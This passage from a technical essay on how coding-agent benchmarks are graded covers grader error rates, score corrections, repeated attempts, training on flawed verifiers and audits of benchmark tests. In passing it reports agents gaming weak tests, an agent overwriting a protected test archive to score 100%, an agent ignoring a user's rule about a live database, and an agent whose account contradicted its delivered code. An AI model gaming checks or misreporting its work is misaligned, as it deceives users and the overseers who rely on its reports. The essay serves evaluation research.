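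That criterion seems fair, since the request covered every warning. No test of the current output could replace the criterion. Giving the fault the same score as a patch that does nothing is more debatable, because a maintainer would probably leave a comment and get a corrected version within minutes.

A language model adapts the tests to prevent false rejects like patch D's. But as with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, the model may remove a fair requirement. To check for both kinds of error, each task's author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution and wrote a valid one that differed from the reference.

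Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls "thoroughness", meaning that the agent meets requirements the request doesn't state but a careful developer would infer. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

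| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Thoroughness criteria can look much like overspecified tests. The difference is whether the agent could have worked out the requirement from the codebase, and here the maintainers decide that. The maintainers' standard is also higher than the one their projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged versions.

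Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. Its own model, SWE-2, is in the table, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model's score on version 1.1. Cognition also published SWE-2's fall from third place among these eight models to sixth on version 2.0, which is evidence against crude favouritism. Still, the company chooses the tasks and runs the models. It also keeps the tasks private, which limits contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading errors, which they describe in one place as fewer false accepts than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page republishes Cognition's data, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it does note that the models ran in different scaffolds, one of which was Devin.

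### Language models and people as judges

FrontierCode uses a model to judge only what its other checks can't. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a model for all the judging. Their SWE-Judge is an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. It reads the request, the reference solution and the submitted code, and can run existing tests or write new ones. It gives one score based on what it read and another based on what it ran.

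On 113 patches, SWE-Judge agreed with human annotators 95.6% of the time. Guan and colleagues also had people settle 93 cases where SWE-Judge and a conventional test script disagreed about a patch. These people sided with SWE-Judge in 94.6% of the cases and with the script in 2.2%. Across all the disagreements the researchers examined, including those on other tasks such as setting up an environment, scripts were too strict in 36% of cases, broke down in 33% and were too lenient in 27%.

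These figures are impressive, but they depend on the judge having the reference solution. Without it, the judge's scores for reading the code rose by 18.4 points, so it was missing faults it would otherwise have caught. The judge is therefore least reliable on new work, which has no reference solution. When it does have one, it may penalize an unusual but sound design, much as an overspecified test does. Its grades could also shift whenever Anthropic updates or retires the underlying model.

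In the hardest setting, where agents also had to set up the environment and write tests, code by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% when SWE-Judge ran it and 61% when SWE-Judge read it. Guan and colleagues attribute such gaps to agents gaming the tests. Some of the difference could also come from clumsy code that wasn't written to game the tests, or from a judge that is too harsh. A judge that agrees with annotators on whether a patch solves a task may still disagree with maintainers on whether to merge it.

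METR's baseline of human patches showed that maintainers don't always agree. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore a noisy measure of quality, though a much better informed one than a test result. Review also takes time because somebody has to read every new patch, whereas a written rubric can be reused. A maintainer spends 40 hours on a FrontierCode task, and the resulting criteria can grade any number of models, as long as the model applying them interprets them as the maintainer intended.

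Tests should grade what they can, a model with a maintainer's rubric should grade the rest, and people should regularly regrade a random sample. The model's scores should be reported separately from the test results so that readers can see how much of a ranking depends on the model's grading.

### What the agent did and what it claimed

Two attempts can produce equally good patches through very different work. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) sorts the actions in SWE-bench Verified transcripts by fixed rules, without a model as judge. Passing attempts differed in how soon they made progress, how much failed work they contained and what they cost. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Sahoo and colleagues more directly compared grading the outcome with grading the process. They found a deficient process behind 10.7% of the passing attempts they examined. Some agents had retried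 blindly, worked in a disordered way or never verified the result.

It isn't obvious that a passing attempt should lose marks for blind retries or unchecked work. A user with a correct patch has little reason to mind a few blind retries, apart from the cost, and Anthropic found that grading agents on a set sequence of steps was too rigid. An agent that never checks its work may have passed by luck, but repeated attempts would show that without anyone grading its process. Process scores seem more useful for finding what to improve in an agent than for deciding whether it passed.

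An agent can produce a correct patch and still fail, for example by touching a live database after the user told it not to. A SWE-bench grader can't detect this because it receives only the patch. *AgentLens* (2026) uses language models to score the end result separately from whether the agent followed the user's explicit rules, and the models cite the parts of the transcript that support each score. In one of its sample reports, five reviews found that the delivered code was unusable or contradicted the agent's account of its work, which is all a user who can't read code can rely on.

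### Which of these could become automatic checks?

Checks on formatting, build rules and the size of a change are already easy to automate. Checking an agent's own tests is harder. FrontierCode requires them to fail on the old code, but a test can fail because of an import error alone, as happened with the tests that rejected patch D. Running the agent's tests on several deliberately wrong patches, as in mutation testing, would be a better check.

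Automated tests can check for known security flaws. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) started from an existing collection of tests, many of which searched the repaired file for a keyword or an error message. An agent could pass those by adding a comment. The replacement tests attack the running program from outside. Functional tests use the same route into the program, so an agent can't pass by switching off the vulnerable feature. The functional tests must pass both before and after the reference fix, while the attack must succeed before it and fail after it. Tests for 215 of 226 vulnerabilities met these conditions. They cover only the attacks that somebody thought to write, so they may miss a flaw that can still be exploited another way.

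A grader can check for damage elsewhere by comparing the patched program with the old one. *DeepDiff* (2026) runs a program before and after a security fix on inputs that don't trigger the vulnerability, and flags any difference in behaviour. This requires neither a reference solution nor new expected results. The same comparison would catch patch C, which changed the result for an empty file. It works best when the request is narrow, because a new feature is supposed to change what the program does, and somebody then has to separate the intended differences from the damage.

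Some of an agent's claims about its own work are easier to check than others. If it reports that all tests pass, a script can rerun them. If it says it changed only one file, the patch will show whether it did. A claim that the new code will be easy to extend is harder to check, because the evidence won't exist until somebody tries to extend it.

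## What does a pass rate mean once grading errors are counted?

A pass rate counts the correct solutions that the grader accepts together with the wrong ones that it also accepts. Let t be an agent's true success rate, a the chance that the grader passes a correct solution, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. The false-accept rate is then b, and the false-reject rate is 1 − a. The observed pass rate r is

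r = a·t + b·(1 − t).

Suppose a grader passes a correct solution with probability a = 0.9 and an incorrect one with probability b = 0.2. An agent that is right half the time scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 55%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.81 + 0.02 = 83%. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28 because grading errors scale every difference by a − b, which is 0.7 here.

| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of failures that are correct |
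|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 11% |
| 67% | 67% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 83% | 2% | 53% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

With this grader, an agent's expected score is always between 20% and 90%. At a true pass rate of 67%, wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, so the expected score is correct even though the grader misjudges many individual solutions. The grader overstates the pass rate of agents below that level and understates it for agents above it.

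### How many passes are wrong?

The false-accept rate, b, is the share of wrong solutions that pass. It is easy to confuse with the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is b·(1 − t)/r. In the table, b is always 20%, but the share of passes that are wrong falls from 18% to 2% as the agent's true success rate, t, rises from 50% to 90%. The last column rises over the same range, which is one reason auditors find so many unfair tests among the failures of strong agents.

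Yu and colleagues' SWE-ABS tests lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the new tests graded every patch correctly and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the agent was wrong on 37.8% of the tasks, including 16.6% where its patch passed the original tests. The share of wrong patches that passed, b, would then be 16.6/37.8, or about 44%, while the share of passes that were wrong would be 16.6/78.8, or about 21%.

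That estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. UTBoost's added tests lowered the same agent's score by only one point, which would put b at about 5%. The original tests also reject some correct patches. In the study by Aggarwal and Hu, counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would add 9 points to the median top-30 agent's score. If the agent rescored with UTBoost had lost 9 points because the tests rejected correct patches, its true rate would be 71.2%, with a at 87% and b at 58%. The 9 points are an upper bound, so these figures are only illustrative.

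### Correcting a score

If a and b are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

t = (r − b)/(a − b).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. With the grader above, an observed pass rate of 69% gives a corrected rate of (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 70%.

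The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of solutions that careful reviewers have judged. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones, so a was 0.871 and b was 0.032. With errors that small, the correction would only change an observed 30% to 32%.

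Coding graders often have larger errors, and labels are expensive. Suppose reviewers find 50 wrong patches, 10 of which the grader passed. The estimate of b is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 33%. If the observed score is 69%, that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere between 63% and 73%, even if a is exactly 0.9.

The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below b. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates were negative, and one error rate was estimated from three labels. Similarly, an observed rate above a gives a corrected rate above 100%.

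The correction becomes less stable as a − b shrinks, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses. This difference, called Youden's J, measures how well a grader separates correct work from wrong work. The formula divides by it, so any error in r grows. If a is 1 and b is 0.44, a 2-point margin of error on the observed score becomes 3.6 points on the corrected one.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

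The error bars on a leaderboard usually show sampling error, the variation from using a limited number of tasks and attempts. For a pass rate r on n independent tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). A score of 78.8% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% margin is about ±3.6 points.

Using four times as many tasks would halve that margin, but the score would converge to r rather than t, and adding tasks would not reveal the difference between them. The top agent lost 16.6 points under the SWE-ABS tests, more than four times its sampling margin.

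Extra attempts at the same tasks reduce uncertainty in a pass rate less than extra tasks do, because all attempts at a task share its tests and difficulty. Aggarwal and Hu therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than individual patches. Treating 30 patches for one task as independent evidence would have made the intervals too narrow.

On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues report pass rates of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 (interval 98.4% to 99.8%) and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 (interval 98.0% to 99.6%). The models differ by two tasks, so their order could easily be due to chance. The intervals don't account for grading errors, so they would be just as wide if the tests still accepted many wrong patches.

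A corrected score needs an interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to calculate one. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting the scores for two conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 to 3.2 points. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7, so the corrected data couldn't show which condition was better.

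### Why one correction can't repair a leaderboard

If a and b were the same for every agent, and a were larger than b, the correction would correct the gaps between scores without changing the ranking. It would subtract the same number from every score and divide each result by the same positive number.

But the SWE-ABS tests did change the ranking, moving the second-place agent to first. For the five highest-scoring agents, the calculation above gives values of b from 35% for the new leader to 44% for the old one. Each estimate is based on fewer than 200 wrong patches, so part of that spread is probably due to chance.

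Agents would have different error rates even if every task treated all agents alike. For example, half the tasks in a benchmark might have fair tests, while the other half have strict tests that reject every second correct solution. No test accepts an incorrect solution. If one agent solves exactly the tasks with fair tests and another solves exactly those with strict tests, both have a true rate of 50%, but the first scores 50% and the second 25%. Each agent's a is an average over the tasks it solves, so a is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

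How often tests accept wrong programs also depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the larger EvalPlus test set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right, so a few simple tests don't expose them.

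Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. This and Iyengar's result can both be true, because Iyengar measured b, the share of wrong programs that pass, while they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 87% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of b, about 12% of the weak model's passes are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger fraction of them pass.

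A value of b measured on last year's agents may therefore be too low for this year's. Reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the grader has the same error rates for all of them, and for coding tests the evidence is against that assumption.

### How agents scored 80.3% when 30% of the tasks were broken

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A score above 70% is consistent with that estimate because OpenAI didn't use "broken" to mean impossible to pass.

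Some broken tasks have a low a, which lowers scores, but others have a high b, which raises them. The human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had weak tests as their main defect, and 24.7% had some other defect, mostly tests that were too strict or requests that left out too much. They judged the other 65.9% sound.

Suppose a model passes 95% of the sound tasks and all of those with weak tests. This gives it 62.6 + 9.4 = 72.0 points. To reach 80.3%, it needs another 8.3 points from the remaining 24.7% of tasks, so it has to pass about a third of them. That pass rate is ordinary, because agents sometimes guess or remember what the developers chose. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 agents passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overspecified, though the benchmark and the agents were different from those here.

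If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks, at most 19.7% can be impossible to pass. Likewise, Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on the repaired version means that at most four of that version's 642 tasks are impossible. Neither score limits how many tasks can be passed with wrong work. The 80.3% therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, but it also doesn't mean that the model solved 80.3% of the tasks correctly.

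### Repeated attempts

When an agent gets several attempts at each task, the scoring rule determines which grading errors matter. Pass@k requires only one pass in k attempts, so each attempt adds a chance that a false accept will count the task as solved. Under pass^k, a false reject on any attempt is enough to fail the task, because all k attempts must pass.

The table shows two extreme agents and a grader that makes each kind of error 5% of the time, independently on every attempt.

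| Attempts | Never correct: pass@k | Never correct: pass^k | Always correct: pass@k | Always correct: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | about 0% | about 100% | 86% |
| 10 | 40% | about 0% | about 100% | 60% |

If a grader has a 5% chance of misjudging each attempt, independently of the others, an agent that can't solve the task has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). An agent that always solves it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. Anthropic recommends pass@k (at least one pass in k attempts) for tools where one success is enough and pass^k (all k attempts pass) where users need consistency. That is sensible, but the main concern is weak tests for developers who use pass@k and overly strict tests for those who use pass^k.

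Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the 5% comes from one task in twenty where the tests accept anything, while the tests for the other nineteen reject every wrong solution. The agent that is never correct would then have a pass@10 of 5%, the same as its pass@1. On most benchmarks, its pass@10 would probably be between 5% and 40%, depending on how much its wrong solutions differ from one another.

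Success is correlated in the same way. Iyengar used data from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which models made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the problems.

If an agent fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its pass rate is almost certainly below 3%. Either the agent almost never writes a correct solution or the grader almost never accepts one. In Anthropic's experience, when a frontier model fails this consistently, the task is usually broken.

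### Choosing the best of many attempts

A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A common method is to generate many solutions and submit one that passes the available tests. Iyengar gives a formula for this. If the attempts at a task are independent and the system submits a random passing solution, the chance that the submission is correct is

(a·t/r)·(1 − (1 − r)^k).

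The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, and more attempts can't improve it. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. The results below are for an easier and a harder task, again with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2.

| True success rate on the task | Attempts | Chance that some attempt passes | Chance that the submission is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
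| 50% | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 50% | 10 | over 99% | 82% |
| 5% | 1 | 24% | 5% |
| 5% | 10 | 93% | 18% |

On the harder task, ten attempts nearly always produce something that passes, and it is usually wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found this ceiling in practice. They used HumanEval's original tests to choose among models' programs and the larger test set to judge the choice. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. As the number of attempts grew, a larger share of the passing programs were wrong, because the models solved the easy problems within a few tries and the later passes came mostly from hard ones. If they had used the original tests for both steps, the wrong programs they chose would have counted as successes.

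They then added a penalty for submitting wrong code. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct submission, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. When it was small, the best number varied a lot between models, so five is not a general rule.

False rejects matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar studied a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With only one patch per task, submitting only patches the judge approved lowered the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there were no others to submit. A strict judge became worthwhile when there were more patches to choose from.

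### Training on the grader's verdicts

Reinforcement learning also selects among attempts, but it changes the model as well. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of learning depends on the sign of a − b. When it is positive, correct solutions score higher on average than incorrect ones, and the model improves. When it is zero the model drifts, and when it is negative the model gets worse. In experiments with a small model and artificial, random grading errors, the direction of learning changed at about zero.

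Their theory predicts that random errors slow training but don't change its final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and broadly agrees, although a model with a fixed training budget may stop before it reaches that result. The review also reports that false accepts did somewhat more damage than false rejects when a − b was the same.

A faulty test suite makes the same mistakes each time a task comes up, and a model can learn to exploit them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new errors each time instead, and notes that this doesn't represent persistent blind spots. In one arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the word "python" triggered a fault that made the grader reward wrong answers. The model's success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. A similar fault that worked only half the time didn't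 cause such a drop. A grader's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training on it will affect a model.

Pass rates are also a poor guide to which training tasks to keep. Zhang and colleagues replaced the tasks their model never solved with tasks it sometimes solved. Training with these replacements raised the average score on two benchmarks by 0.9 points over the starting model, compared with 1.4 points for training on the original tasks.

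They also found that at least 26% of the distinct passing patches on their audited tasks were wrong, and added tests that caught about a quarter of these. The model's pass rate on the affected tasks was about 13 points lower during training with the new tests than during training without them. Most of this drop came from stricter grading, since regrading patches from the earlier training runs with the new tests lowered their pass rate by about as much. Scores on the two benchmarks didn't change detectably, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so the scores couldn't have shown whether the model had learned to write fewer of them.

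## How can a grader be checked and repaired?

A perfect grader would pass every solution that meets the request and fail all others. Nobody can check directly that a grader does this, because even a small task has endless possible solutions. But people can run the grader on solutions whose correct grades they know, search the request and the tests for mismatches, or ask someone to solve the task from the request alone. Some of these checks take a few minutes of computer time per task, and others take hours of an engineer's time.

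### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published an earlier version of this standard in July 2025. Their checklist divides it into two conditions. "Task validity" means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. "Outcome validity" means that the agent gets a passing grade if and only if it succeeded. The checklist covers these conditions with practical questions, such as whether the agent can reach the answers, whether the environment is frozen, and whether somebody has verified the tests.

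In an assessment of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. In τ-bench, where agents serve airline and shop customers, the customer requests something the rules forbid in 38% of the airline tasks. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could overwrite the contents without the password and score 100% without solving any tasks.

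The checklist takes little effort to apply and is good at catching design faults like these, but many of its questions are about whether the developers took a precaution, not whether it worked. For example, people had vetted the tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, and many were still too weak or too strict. Finding such errors requires trying the grader on actual solutions.

### Removing part of the reference solution

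The easiest trials run the grader on the reference solution, which must pass, and on an empty patch, which must fail. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at ByteDance and two universities add several more. They make slightly wrong solutions by removing or changing part of the reference solution. They also delete the grader's checks one at a time to see whether any trial solution reveals that a check is missing. A person examines every unexpected grade, and the researchers repeat all the runs three times where the benchmark allows it.

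Removing parts is a form of mutation testing. On the line counter, it would produce patch C and reveal the missing test for empty files.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at ByteDance used this method on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of 113 original tasks. Its tests were written by hand to accept any implementation with the requested functionality, and the team considered them the strongest official graders it examined. The team removed one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time from each reference solution. On 36 of the 106 usable tasks, at least one incomplete version still got full marks.

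This check needs only the reference solution and some computer time, but someone has to inspect the results. When the team removed single lines instead of hunks, an incomplete version got full marks on 50 tasks. On at least 18 of them, the missing line was only a comment or documentation. A hunk can also contain something the request doesn't require, so some of the 36 tasks may be sound.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team cut reference scripts short or damaged the output files, for example by changing a number or deleting a record, and then inspected the results by hand. The tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered results, but 34 of those still met every requirement. The other 10 exposed faults in six tasks.

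A grader can reject patches known to be wrong and still be weak. On 138 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the tests consistently rejected both the empty patch and, where one could be made, a reference solution with one line missing. Yet other studies have found weak tests throughout that benchmark. This check can miss them because agents make many mistakes that don't resemble a correct patch with a line deleted.

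### Trying many different patches

A broader check uses patches that agents wrote. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 of these patches and used them to examine tests written by coding agents. The patches cover 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and the official tests accept 27,749 of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its tests were fully correct on only 9.21% of the tasks. To count as fully correct, they had to fail on the old code, pass with the reference solution, and give the right grade to every other patch for the task, about 133 on average. The tests met the first two conditions on 59.29% of the tasks. They rejected 89% of the incorrect patches on average, but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Getting the right result on the old code and the reference solution is therefore weak evidence that a test suite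 is a good grader.

The 9.21% is low partly because a single wrong grade fails a task, and because Lu, Wang and colleagues left out tasks that were easy to write tests for. The figure also depends on the official tests being right. One task concerns a setting in the web server Caddy that lists the addresses it should use. GPT-5.6 Sol's test rejected a patch that the official tests accept, because it required an error when the list was empty, which nobody had requested. It also accepted a patch that the official tests reject, because it didn't check the order of the addresses. The request doesn't specify the order either, so it is debatable whether Sol's test or the official tests were wrong.

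Veritas is mainly meant to have a model write the whole grader from the request and starting environment, without seeing a reference solution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its graders rejected an empty attempt on 97% of tasks but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that graders written by models are mostly too strict, while official graders are more often too lenient. A model can suggest missing tests, but somebody should try those tests on several correct solutions before using them.

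### Writing tests for each passing attempt

Tests written in advance can miss mistakes that nobody anticipated. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running GPT-5.5 check each passing attempt separately for faults.

1. The agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the attempt's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It splits the request into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests check.
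3. It looks for code that the official tests never run, signs of shortcuts and other likely faults.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference solution passes and the attempt fails.
5. A second agent compares these tests with the request and discards any that demand something the request doesn't ask for.

An attempt counts as refuted if it fails at least one of the remaining tests.

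| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

Nearly two thirds of the attempts come from DeepSWE, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. The 7.6% for SWE-bench Verified is within the range of earlier estimates.

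Some of the refuted patches are plainly wrong. One SWE-Bench Pro task requires the music server Navidrome to record each album's image files in a new database column. An agent wrote code that uses the column but never created it. The official test passed because it only checks that scanning a folder finds `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's own database tests fail with this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

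Other cases depend on how someone reads the request. In a DeepSWE task for the monitoring tool Updo, a counter tracks successful checks after a failure. The request doesn't say whether the counter should already be back at zero when the program reports a recovery. The reference solution reports 0, but all seven passing attempts reported 2. Yao and colleagues classify a request as ambiguous when it only implies a requirement and most models skip it, which is the case for 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The rule seems reasonable, though it also attributes mistakes that most models share to the request.

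The method also assumes that the reference solution does everything the request asks. If it doesn't, the agent discards fair tests that the solution fails. GPT-5.5 made all the judgments, including the review, so the reviewer may share the first agent's misreadings. When Wang and colleagues examined SWE-bench patches by hand, they couldn't reach a verdict on two thirds of them, so an automatic audit that settles nearly every case is probably deciding some of them arbitrarily.

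These results also cast doubt on some of the labels in SWEPatchTest. The model used to screen out tasks with weak tests kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34% of the DeepSWE patches labeled correct, and some of the patches they rejected may actually be incorrect.

### How reliable are model auditors?

An auditor's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of real defects that it finds. Yao and colleagues measured both for a cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost $4,037 for three benchmarks, 15% of the full audit's cost. The cheaper version caught 72% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted, but the full audit had cleared about half of the attempts that the cheaper version refuted. The cheaper version is therefore useful for finding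 tasks to inspect but too imprecise for correcting scores. These figures measure only agreement with the full audit, which also makes errors.

*Task Verification Bench* uses a better standard, based on defects that benchmark authors have acknowledged and fixed. A model sees the original version of a task and has to find the defect. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* reports that GPT-5.4 correctly identified 35% to 60% of the defects, depending on the benchmark. Counting any flag on a defective task as a detection overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. Under that looser rule, an auditor that flagged every task for a made-up reason would have perfect recall, but its reports wouldn't help anyone repair the tasks.

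Auditors also disagree with one another. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models audited the same 50 bioinformatics tasks, and the number of problems each reported ranged from 43 to 114.

Running code can settle some of these disagreements. The Veritas team had a model audit the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and it reported 723 faults. A second model tried to refute each report and rejected any that it found doubtful, which left 158. The team then tested 70 of these by running a solution that should expose the fault. They confirmed 36 and refuted 2, while the rest were inconclusive or failed to run. In one confirmed case, a grader for a data-processing task gave full marks even if every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

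The surviving reports were therefore mostly right when the team could test them. The second model rejected 565 reports, and it is unclear how many of those described real faults. It rejected most of them for exaggerating a fault's severity or treating an intended design as a fault, and only 4% for misreading code or inventing numbers.

People seem to agree better on at least part of this work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether each of 158 failures was caused by the agent or the task. Their agreement was above 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But people also miss defects. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 each received three hours of human review on average, according to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*, yet Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks.

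### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in autumn 2026, combined model audits with expert review. Dan and colleagues first repaired 40 container images, then ran an automated audit that flagged 387 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and repeated the audit until about 700 of the 731 passed.

Two further audits then flagged 200 tasks. In one, a model compared each request with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some defects are easy to miss until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

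Twenty-three contracted engineers reviewed the flags in 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. Each worked in a programming language they use professionally. They had to say whether each claimed defect was real and cite the line that showed it. The release includes 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired, and leaves out 89 that were discarded. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks once, under its main defect.

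| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the request doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Request contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Request gives away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading code or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The engineers could add a missing requirement or correct a mistake in a request, but they could not rewrite the request to match a wrong test, and they didn't change tests to match requests. In one discarded task, the request said that a function takes one type of object, but the test passed it another. Changing the request would have made the task consistent but left a faulty test as the standard. The engineers also discarded tasks whose tests depended on details of how the developers wrote the fix, because explaining those details in the request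 would give away the solution.

The review also shows how accurate the two later audits were. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often claims that the request gave away the solution, so precision was at most about 78%. Recall seems to have been much lower for unstated requirements, since confirmed flags account for only 47 of the 141 tasks with this defect. A final review of the whole benchmark found the other 94. Some of those may have been edited only as a precaution, but a model's failure to find a defect clearly doesn't prove that a task is sound.

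### Solving the task from the request alone

The most expensive check was a blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution, wrote a solution from the revised request. The team kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

This is a good check for missing requirements, because the person who repairs a request knows what the tests expect and can easily leave out something that now seems obvious. But one passing solution doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass. It also doesn't show whether the tests reject wrong solutions, since a test that accepts everything would accept the engineer's work too.

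Another team repaired the same benchmark differently. Dan and colleagues report that SWE-Bench Pro Verified refined 102 tasks in which users or outside auditors had found problems, and checked the changes by having models attempt the tasks. This takes less work, but a model that remembers the original fix may pass even if the request is still incomplete. Starting from reported problems also leaves unreported ones in place. The Verified team also closed leaks by blocking access to code-hosting sites and hiding leftover test files. After that, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

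### What does 99.4% mean?

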